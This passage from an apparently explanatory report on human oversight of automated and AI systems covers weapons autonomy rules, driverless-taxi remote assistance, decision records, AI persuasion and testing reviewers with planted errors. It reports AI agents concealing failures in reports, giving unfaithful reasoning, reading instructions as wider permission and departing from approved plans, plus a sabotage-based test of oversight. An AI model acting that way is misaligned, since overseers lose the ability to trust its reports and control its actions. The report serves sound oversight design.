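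The two situations call for different limits. A battery facing a missile barrage might fire automatically within a defined area, while one that detects a single unexpected target might use part of the minute available to seek confirmation. People would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a barrage, and operators would need to practise switching between the two modes. Review after the first shooting did not prevent the second, which happened about ten days later.

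### US rules for autonomous weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons relies mainly on decisions made before the weapon is in use. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that leaves much to interpretation. It does not require a person to approve each attack.

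Before formal development, three senior officials must approve the weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military puts it into use, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. They must verify, among other things, that realistic tests have accounted for what an enemy might do, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that its operators have adequate training. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

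The weapon must complete its attacks within limits of time and area, set in advance, that are consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing. Asking helps only if the communications link works and there is time for an answer, so ending the attack is more dependable, though it may leave the weapon's own side exposed. The controls must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

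The directive exempts some weapons from senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too urgent or numerous for slower responses, provided they target objects and not people. A battery like Patriot could qualify when defending a base against missiles. The exemption makes sense because such defences have a narrow purpose and a human supervisor, but they leave the least time for judgment during use, which is a reason to examine their limits especially carefully beforehand. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's requirements for testing and human judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in urgent cases.

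According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether a newer version has replaced it.

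The dispute over the revision is partly about speed. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defense secretary in a letter about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. CSIS argues that the United States should start experimenting in training exercises now because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in combat. These positions are compatible as long as the experiments give the senior officials the evidence they need and do not replace the review.

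CSIS also wants the definition to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. A drone might need a person's approval to fire even though software has already made the important decision by choosing the target. Just Security prefers tighter definitions to a complete rewrite. The existing definition depends on what a system does, so the Pentagon could perhaps cover such software by clarifying the directive's scope.

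In June 2026, US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. Humans could exercise that authority by approving each attack or by setting limits beforehand, but an attack that lasts seconds leaves no time for approval.

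### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis face a similar problem. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 13 metres a second, so a remote worker could not approve braking for a child in time. Waymo, the largest American operator, has its cars handle the driving themselves. When a car encounters a confusing situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a remote worker a question or request a suggested route. The car's software can reject the suggestion, and it keeps control of the steering and brakes.

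This arrangement works best when the car can wait safely for an answer. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles. That is about one worker for every 43 vehicles, which may be plenty if requests are rare and arrive at different times.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 led many Waymo cars to request human help at once. The cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked for confirmation first. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and added to congestion. Each stationary car may have been in a safe state by itself, but many together could block a street that an ambulance needed.

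If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 workers can answer 140 requests a minute. With 500 cars asking at once, the last one would wait more than three and a half minutes, even if every worker were free at the start. Staffing for the average number of requests would not prevent this. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. In effect, it chose to let the cars do more on their own, which shortens the queue but also removes some human checks.

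### Airliners with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly during the cruise while the other rests, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. A more ambitious proposal would have only one pilot for the whole flight. A study of both ideas, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2025, concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that even the first arrangement would be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty.

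The study raised concerns about a lone pilot becoming ill or falling asleep, the loss of cross-checking, and sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking. A resting pilot is on board but may not be available within the time budget. If an emergency leaves two minutes to act, and the resting pilot needs ten to wake, reach the seat and understand the situation, the pilot at the controls must handle it alone.

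Better automation could reduce the need for a second pilot in specific tasks, as TCAS does for avoiding other aircraft. It would also have to detect when the remaining pilot could no longer respond, and then fly and land safely without help. The Boeing captain's quick reaction at Überlingen shows that one pilot can follow a simple, well-rehearsed instruction, but it is weak evidence of how one pilot would handle unfamiliar problems, where a second person may be most useful.

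### Agreement among machines

Machines can compare answers in milliseconds, so a vote among several of them might substitute for a human quorum when there is no time to consult one. According to Hobbs and Li, most aircraft already have three or four copies of some systems and use voting to identify one that has failed. They caution that voting may not work as well for AI, which can fail in unusual ways.

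If three machines each misjudge 1% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong in about 0.03% of cases. If half of each machine's errors instead come from a camera that all three share, a bad image misleads them all, and the majority is wrong in about 0.51% of cases, 17 times as often. The machines still agree almost all the time, and their votes don't show which agreements came from a bad image.

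TCAS would have prevented the collision at Überlingen if both crews had followed it, but it has a similar weakness. Each unit relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports. If that altitude is wrong, the two units can coordinate correctly and still choose a bad manoeuvre. Separate sensors help here, but machines trained on the same examples, like the panels of AI advisers described earlier, may still make the same mistakes.

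Designers should also treat the lack of a reply from a second system as missing evidence, especially if that system is known to be unreliable. Patriot could query an aircraft's IFF equipment, but an aircraft with a broken unit doesn't reply, and neither does a missile. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had often performed poorly in training exercises too.

Disagreement among machines is more informative than agreement, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. It can trigger a safe state or a call to a person before anyone has decided which machine to believe. For the water system, a single warning of a pressure surge could be enough to open the relief valve briefly, because doing so causes little harm. Cutting off the hospital's supply should still need human approval, or limits that people have agreed beforehand, however many machines recommend it.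 Acting on a single warning also increases false alarms. If three machines each independently raise a false alarm in 1% of normal cases, the valve will open unnecessarily in about 3% of them.

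## Recording reasons and assigning responsibility

Whether people approve an action in real time or set limits for it in advance, someone may later ask why they allowed it. The organisation then needs a record of their reasons and a person who can answer for the decision. Both are harder to provide when a machine proposed the action and supplied some of the reasons.

### Explanations and justifications

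An explanation of a system's output describes what produced it, while a justification shows why the proposed action is right under the rules and the facts. In the chlorine example, suppose the water system reports that it based its proposal on sensor 7 detecting bacteria and on similar readings having preceded contamination before. Engineers confirm this from the logs. The explanation is accurate, but it doesn't justify the action, because sensor 7 failed its last calibration and the town's rules require a laboratory sample before anyone exceeds the normal dose.

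Conversely, if a fresh sample contains bacteria and the hospital has another source of water for its dialysis patients, reviewers may be able to justify the dose without knowing how the system arrived at it. Engineers would still want the explanation because it helps them find faults and predict when the system will go wrong, but reviewers deciding on a single action mainly need the justification.

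An AI agent's explanation of its own actions may be inaccurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasoning that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. This is a further reason to keep a separate software log of what an agent does.

### Reasons that persuade whether or not they are right

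A fluent argument can persuade people to approve a bad action. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not have solved the problems themselves. Each of five versions went to a separate group of 25 people. The material shown across these versions included a reasoning trace, which is the text a model generates before its answer, and one-sided and two-sided arguments that a second model wrote afterwards.

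| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5, so people judged slightly better with it. With so few participants, a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Still, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which matters most when a wrong approval is dangerous.

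Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI-written reasons help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making them more accurate on average. The explanations also slowed decisions and made their timing less predictable. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by contrast, people answering questions from the American law school admission test were right 72.5% of the time with AI-written explanations and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone. They also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's mistakes with explanations and 27.5% without.

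The difference is probably because a law school test question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, while a prediction usually does not. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites earlier work arguing similarly that explanations rarely improve joint performance because they do not help people verify the answer. The statement "the laboratory found bacteria at 1.40 p.m.", with a link to the result, is therefore more useful in an approval request than a paragraph on the dangers of bacteria.

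The number of reasons can also persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, AI systems shifted people's views on British policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had prepared for hours. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters.

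Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much people felt it had lied or made things up.

The participants were discussing politics rather than approving actions, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. A reviewer with access to the original records can check more than the participants could. Most of the persuasive effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, but that fading helps little when an approval takes effect within minutes.

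The software could limit a proposal to a few reasons, each linked to its evidence, and show the strongest case against the action beside them. A short list matters because if checking a claim takes one minute, checking 37 takes more than half an hour. Reviewers should also write their own reasons, because signing an AI's draft shows only that they found it acceptable.

### When having to give reasons improves judgment

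In psychology, "accountability" means expecting to have to justify a judgment to someone. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, described as conservative, or did not describe. Some people wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and others afterwards.

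The results supported three predictions. People who knew their audience's views and had not yet committed to a position moved towards those views. People who did not know their audience's views considered more sides of the question, as though preparing for any objection. Once people had committed to a position, accountability led them to spend most of their effort defending it.

On a typical approval screen, the reviewer clicks "approve" and then fills in a box headed "reasons". This order is the most likely to make reviewers defend the decision they have just made. The form should instead ask for the main considerations on each side before it asks for a decision. Reviewers should know from the start that somebody will question their reasons, but not which answer that person would prefer. The experiment behind this advice measured how people thought about political questions with no agreed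 answer, so it does not show that asking for considerations first would help reviewers catch more errors.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces biases, amplifies them or has no effect, and Hall (2015) notes that they found it can both reduce and amplify them. In a simulated meeting described in *Do the Right Thing*, for example, accountability sometimes led advertising agency staff to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A reviewer in a company that is behind schedule might similarly write what the project manager hopes to read.

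An organisation can hold people accountable for how they make decisions or for the outcomes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experimental research that emphasises the benefits of judging the process, and discusses blind spots in that research. Suppose reviewers approve 100 actions that each have a 1% chance of failing, and the benefits justify the risk. On average one will fail, and punishing whoever approved it would teach reviewers to refuse sound actions. But people judged only on process may fill in every part of the form without caring whether the action is safe. An organisation could examine the process in individual cases and track outcomes across many cases.

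Accountability might also reduce automation bias, which can be strong even when people know a machine is fallible. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges during simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid. Those with the aid knew it made mistakes and that the gauges were always right. Yet when it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about four times out of six. They also missed an average of 2.4 of the six events the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for students without the aid.

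In a later laboratory experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer such errors if they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, unless they were accountable.

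With airline pilots, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more inclined both to feel responsible and to check. Professionals may also feel accountable without being told they are. Adding a signature box may therefore achieve very little for experienced reviewers.

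### What a decision record should contain

A record should let someone who was not there reconstruct what the reviewers decided, what they knew and what the system then did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls for an auditable chain linking the source data, recommendation, decision, action and effect. The record should keep these stages separate because a system can recommend one thing, people can approve another and the software can carry out a third. The table shows a record for an action that needs approval from two of three reviewers.

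| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Action and limits | Raise the chlorine dose at Hill Road from 1.0 to 1.8 milligrams per litre for up to six hours |
| Condition | The hospital first confirms that a tanker has delivered clean water |
| Evidence seen | Laboratory sample from 1.40 p.m., pressure readings from 2.05 p.m., specifications of the dialysis filters |
| Judgments before discussion | Chemist: approve, 90% confident. Network engineer: reject, 60%. Hospital manager: reject, 80%. |
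| Final judgments | Chemist and hospital manager approve, network engineer rejects |
| Reasons | The sample confirms bacteria, a lower dose would act too slowly, and the tanker protects dialysis patients |
| Dissent | A closed valve could trap heavily chlorinated water in the Mill Street district |
| Expiry | 3.30 p.m. if the higher dose has not started, and 9.30 p.m. at the latest |
| Who may revoke | Any reviewer or the duty manager. The dose then returns to 1.0 and the town tells residents to boil water. |
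| Who answers for the decision | The duty manager, by name |
| What happened | Software log of doses, later water samples |

The evidence field should list what reviewers opened, with the version and time, instead of everything in the files. If someone later finds a report that would have changed the decision, the organisation can tell whether the reviewers ignored it or never received it.

The software should lock reviewers' first judgments before discussion starts and add corrections as new entries. In the example, the hospital manager changed from rejecting to approving because of the tanker. Without that reason in the record, a reader could not tell whether the manager had learned something or given in. The first judgments can also be used to estimate whether reviewers make the same mistakes.

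Recording dissent is useful before anything goes wrong. Because the engineer's objection is on record, staff know to test the water in the Mill Street district and what result should make them stop. The revocation field has to specify what staff do after stopping because, as with aircraft and ventilators, stopping alone may be dangerous. If staff returned to the normal dose without warning residents, the residents would go on drinking contaminated water.

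Writing records takes reviewers' time, so full records make sense only for the most serious actions. The organisation described earlier handles 40 single approvals and 10 double approvals a day. If both reviewers of each double approval spend five minutes on a record, that takes 100 minutes. Single approvals add another 20 minutes if the software fills in most of the record and the reviewer spends 30 seconds adding one reason. Together, the records take up two of the ten reviewer-hours available.

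Requiring detailed records may also make people write defensively, with a lawyer in mind. An organisation can promise not to use honest mistakes in staff appraisals, but it usually can't promise that a court will never see the record. It should let reviewers know who may read what they write.

### Why an approval must cover a specific action

In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had read routine instructions as wider permission. A system could make the same mistake with an approval to "deal with the contamination", taking it to cover the higher dose, the closure of a main or the silencing of an alarm that keeps interrupting the work. The reviewers considered the evidence for only one of these actions, so they cannot fairly be held responsible for the others.

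Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But an agent can depart from its plan, and a record that says only "plan approved" would make every later departure look authorised. The record should list the actions that the approval covers.

Narrow approvals also create extra work, because a system approved to give a dose of exactly 1.8 needs new approval if 1.7 turns out to be enough. Reviewers can avoid this by approving a range, as long as they would accept every value in it. For routine actions, they can grant a standing permission, which needs its own record with a limit on each use, a limit on the total, an end date and an owner. Without these, the permission may remain in force after everyone who understood the reasons for it has left.

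If one agent passes part of a job to another, the same limits must still apply. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend a separate log entry for each handoff. The second agent should never gain more authority than the first had, and it should not treat the first agent's request as human approval.

### Who answers for a joint decision

When several people sign off on a decision, it can become unclear who is responsible, so one named person should answer for the whole decision and everyone else for their own part. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that organisations have to assign oversight explicitly. It distinguishes people who oversee individual outputs in real time from those who monitor the system over longer periods and those who enforce the rules.

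Suppose the higher chlorine dose damages the dialysis filters and harms a patient. Who should answer for this depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The hospital manager misread the filter specifications | The hospital manager |
| The approval request left the specifications out | Whoever is responsible for the design of the requests |
| The system gave a dose of 2.4 instead of 1.8 | The supplier or the engineers who maintain the controls |
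| Reviewers had two minutes because the roster was too short | The managers who set the roster |
| The group overlooked a known risk when it weighed the options | The duty manager, for the decision as a whole |

Several of these may be true at once, and one person's fault does not cancel another's. Answering for something means explaining it and helping to put it right. It leads to punishment only in cases such as recklessness or dishonesty.

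### What teams of AI agents show

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether naming one responsible member makes a team of AI agents safer. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No software could do both, so the agents had to trade safety against cost. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

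With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and about 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm they found. Single agents' average advantage across the models was 24 points, which fell to 4 when the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The researchers attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility.

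Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close it either. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked better, raising the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, for a gain of about 32 points.

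The evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. The AI model that labelled the three behaviours in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels. The researchers reduced this risk, but did not remove it, by requiring a quotation to support each label. They also could not randomly assign which teams tested their software, so those teams may have differed in other ways. In a second task, a news recommender, the gap was between 3 and 17 points, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of it for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic.

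No people took part, so the study can't show that a safety lead would help a human team. An AI agent may ignore a problem outside its assignment because its training rewards following instructions closely, while a person might ignore it for fear of offending a colleague. The agents also divided up a job, whereas reviewers usually all judge the same action.

The results apply most directly to autonomous systems that are themselves teams of agents. For people, better evidence comes from the monitoring experiments described earlier, in which pairs worked harder when each member expected individual feedback. The AI study still suggests an arrangement worth testing with people, provided the human lead has authority similar to that of the agent, which could rewrite any file. A safety officer who can only send memos has too little authority for the comparison to hold.

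### Blame without control

The named person must also be able to influence the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled. That person protects the machine and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The EDPS quotes Elish's warning that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute, which is often the only role that automation leaves them.

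In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. According to the EDPS, US investigators found that the distraction kept the driver from acting in time and that Uber's design did not do enough to ensure that drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

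This case fits Elish's description only in part. The driver was there to watch the road and could have done so, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine that seldom needed help, a task people are known to do badly. The EDPS recommends that investigators look for causes in alarms, procedures and design before they blame the operator. But an inquiry that blames "the system" may end with nobody having to change anything, so it should name whoever was responsible for each of those parts.

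Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. People often cannot provide the required oversight, but the rules still make a system look safe enough to use. They also shift responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Green would require an agency to show, before using a system, that it is suitable for the decision and that people can oversee it.

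The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its providers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it.

Two fair replies to Green are that even weak oversight stops some harm, and that demanding proof in advance could delay systems that would do better than the people now making the decisions. But neither justifies deploying a system that is acceptable only if its reviewers are excellent. If a system proposes ten dangerous actions a day, reviewers who catch 80% would let two through, while reviewers who did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment would let through between eight and nine. An organisation that could not tolerate eight or nine needs evidence before deployment that its reviewers can catch 80%.

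To define how much control people need for it to be fair to hold them responsible, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for "meaningful human control". Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if they did. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

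A relief valve that opens automatically during a pressure surge could meet both conditions without anyone approving each opening. It tracks the relevant reasons if it opens to save the main but stays shut while someone is working in the outlet pipe. It meets the tracing condition if an engineer understands its limits and accepts responsibility for them. A system with a human in the loop could fail both conditions if that person approves every action without understanding any of them.

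The account leaves open whose reasons the system should track when they conflict, as when the chemist's reasons favour a higher chlorine dose and the hospital manager's favour a lower one. A defender could answer that the organisation's decision procedure should settle such conflicts and the system should track the result. An organisation can also easily satisfy the tracing condition nominally, by naming a senior manager who understands the system in general but could not have foreseen the particular failure. The condition is more demanding if it requires someone who knew about that kind of failure and had the power to prevent it.

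The interface may affect whether people recognise their responsibility. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that software could erode accountability by weakening users' sense of moral agency. For example, labelling a button "Continue" instead of "Raise the dose for 20,000 people" hides the fact that the user is making a decision.

### What reviewers need in order to refuse

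Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system. Besides a working override button, reviewers need the authority to use it, competence, time, the power to refuse without penalty, and no personal stake in approval.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the result, but according to the EDPS, they had too little training, too much work and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

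A competent reviewer knows both the subject and how the system fails. The EDPS recommends training reviewers on real examples of wrong output, which research suggests can reduce automation bias. For example, before approving chlorine doses, a chemist should have seen a case in which a faulty sensor led the system to propose a convincing but wrong dose.

The rules should let reviewers refuse an action when they cannot tell whether it is safe, without having to prove that it is dangerous. Stopping a safe action should not count against a reviewer unless the reviewer was careless, and someone other than the manager who wanted the action should decide whether that was the case. The organisation can check whether reviewers are protected by looking at what happened to those who refused. If no one has ever refused, either the proposals have been very good or reviewers don't feel free to object.

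A stake in approval can undermine reviewers who are otherwise equipped to do the job. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their performance targets were based on the number issued, and many processed them without a proper review.

Removing such targets may not be enough. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests. At least one reviewer of the gravest actions should come from outside the team that benefits, and preferably from outside the organisation. Outsiders may know less about the system, so they need training and paid time to learn it. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes limiting how long people serve in oversight roles.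 Such a limit would make outside reviewers less likely to adopt the organisation's view of what should be approved.

Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. An organisation that can't give its reviewers that ability should take their names off the approvals and restrict what the system may do.

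## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Reviewers may have the time, authority and training to refuse a dangerous action and still fail to notice it. An organisation can't learn how often this happens from real errors alone, because serious ones are rare and the ones reviewers miss may never be discovered. It can find out by planting requests it knows to be wrong among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers stop.

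### A test plan

1. List the errors that reviewers must catch, such as a wrong chlorine dose, a valve that supplies the hospital or an action nobody asked for.
2. Plant realistic examples of each among the normal requests, along with some unusual but sound requests.
3. Measure the catch rate on the errors and the false stops on the sound requests.
4. Repeat the test when requests are arriving quickly and when reviewers are near the end of a shift.
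5. Repeat it after any significant change to the system, the staff or the request form.

The test should include requests without errors, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Reviewers should also give a reason for each rejection, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as a catch.

The software should choose at random when each error appears, so that the late ones are no harder than the early ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' catch rate was lower later in the session, so a short test would have overrated them. An organisation that plants errors all year can study fatigue from its own records. CASRA (2024), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study that examined the effects of workload and time on task, using 669,168 decisions that 1,706 airport baggage screeners made on planted images.

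Planted errors should also be rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. If half the requests in a test are wrong, reviewers will probably do better than they do in their normal work.

### Planting errors without causing harm

Many airports already plant errors, using a method called threat image projection. Software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the screen immediately shows whether it was a planted one. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, so the test doesn't hide a real threat. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports add threats to the images of 1%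 to 4% of bags.

For the town's water system, a planted request could be a copy of a real one with one detail changed, such as a valve number. The controls must be unable to carry it out, even if the reviewer approves it. Engineers could mark each planted request with a code that the controls reject, and test this in a simulator first. The false information should appear only in the approval request, because other staff might act on a false reading on a shared display.

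The screen should show that the case was a test as soon as the reviewer answers. Otherwise, a reviewer who has just rejected a poisonous dose may start warning hospitals. Someone on duty should know the test schedule and be able to cancel tests during a real emergency.

Errors that develop over many steps are harder to plant in live work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes telling an AI to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws in a separate test environment, then measuring the share that the organisation's oversight detects. The paper rates the feasibility as low to moderate, partly because the environment has to mirror real work.

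Reviewers should know in advance that the organisation plants errors, but not when. If they discover that it has been testing them secretly, they may resent it and dismiss the next real danger as another test. They should treat every request as real, since the right response to a dangerous request is the same whether or not it is a test.

Reviewers should also know who will see their results. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their performance on planted images, and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data in appraisals. A fairer arrangement would give reviewers their own results, use those results only for training and show managers only the team's figures. Reviewers would still get the individual feedback that made pairs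 work harder in the monitoring experiments described earlier.

### Whether planted errors predict real performance

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of these threats also did better when auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence for baggage screening, although an earlier study by other researchers found such a link in one dataset but not another. Judging whether to close a valve is a different skill from searching an image, so other organisations should check their own test results against real incidents.

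Reviewers must not be able to tell which errors were planted. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found visible flaws in about one in six planted images, though these had only a small effect on detection. An organisation could ask someone who did not write the planted requests to pick them out of a batch that also contains real ones. If that person does much better than chance, the planted requests need more work.

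Planting errors may also make reviewers better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to search for a T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the normal trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback, of which half or all contained a T depending on the version of the experiment, helped the students find more of the Ts in the normal trials without noticeably more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind appeared in the added trials.

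An organisation that plants only wrong doses may therefore make its reviewers better at catching wrong doses but little else. It should vary the errors it plants, and keep some kinds out of routine use to test whether reviewers notice unfamiliar ones.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose reviewers really miss 5% of errors. The chance that they would catch all of 59 planted errors is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or about 4.9%. If they do catch all 59, the organisation can therefore say with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below 5%. The general formula for a test with no misses is:

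number of errors needed = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − highest acceptable miss rate)

The answer is rounded up. Any misses mean that the organisation needs a larger test to support the same claim.

| Planted errors | Misses | Highest miss rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Ten errors are too few to measure a catch rate precisely, even if reviewers catch every one. Reviewers who miss one error in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. If they catch eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 44% to 97%, which covers both poor and excellent reviewers. If they catch 80 out of 100, the interval runs from 71% to 87%.

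These calculations assume that the planted errors resemble the real ones and that each is a separate test. Showing the same wrong dose 59 times would test only one error. The result is also a team average. If ten reviewers share the 59 errors, each sees about six, so one careless reviewer could easily go unnoticed.

Judging individuals takes much more data. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the results have consequences for the individual. By the standard formula, which fit their data, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per screener and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

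The organisation described earlier sends reviewers 50 actions a day. If it adds planted errors equal to 3% of that number, an average of 1.5 a day, it will take about 39 working days to reach 59. Testing normal and heavy workloads separately, with 59 errors in each, would take at least twice as long. Extra sessions with old cases would be quicker, but reviewers would know that nothing was at stake.

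### Comparing four arrangements

An AI might have caught the same errors alone, so a high catch rate doesn't show that the reviewers are responsible for it. The organisation should therefore give comparable cases to a person alone, the AI alone, one person with the AI, and the full group arrangement. It should assign cases at random and never show the same person a case twice. The results in this table are invented.

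| Arrangement | Dangerous actions caught | Sound actions blocked | Staff time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 5% | 3 minutes |
| AI alone | 90% | 4% | None |
| One person with the AI | 88% | 3% | 3 minutes |
| Full group | 96% | 9% | 12 minutes |

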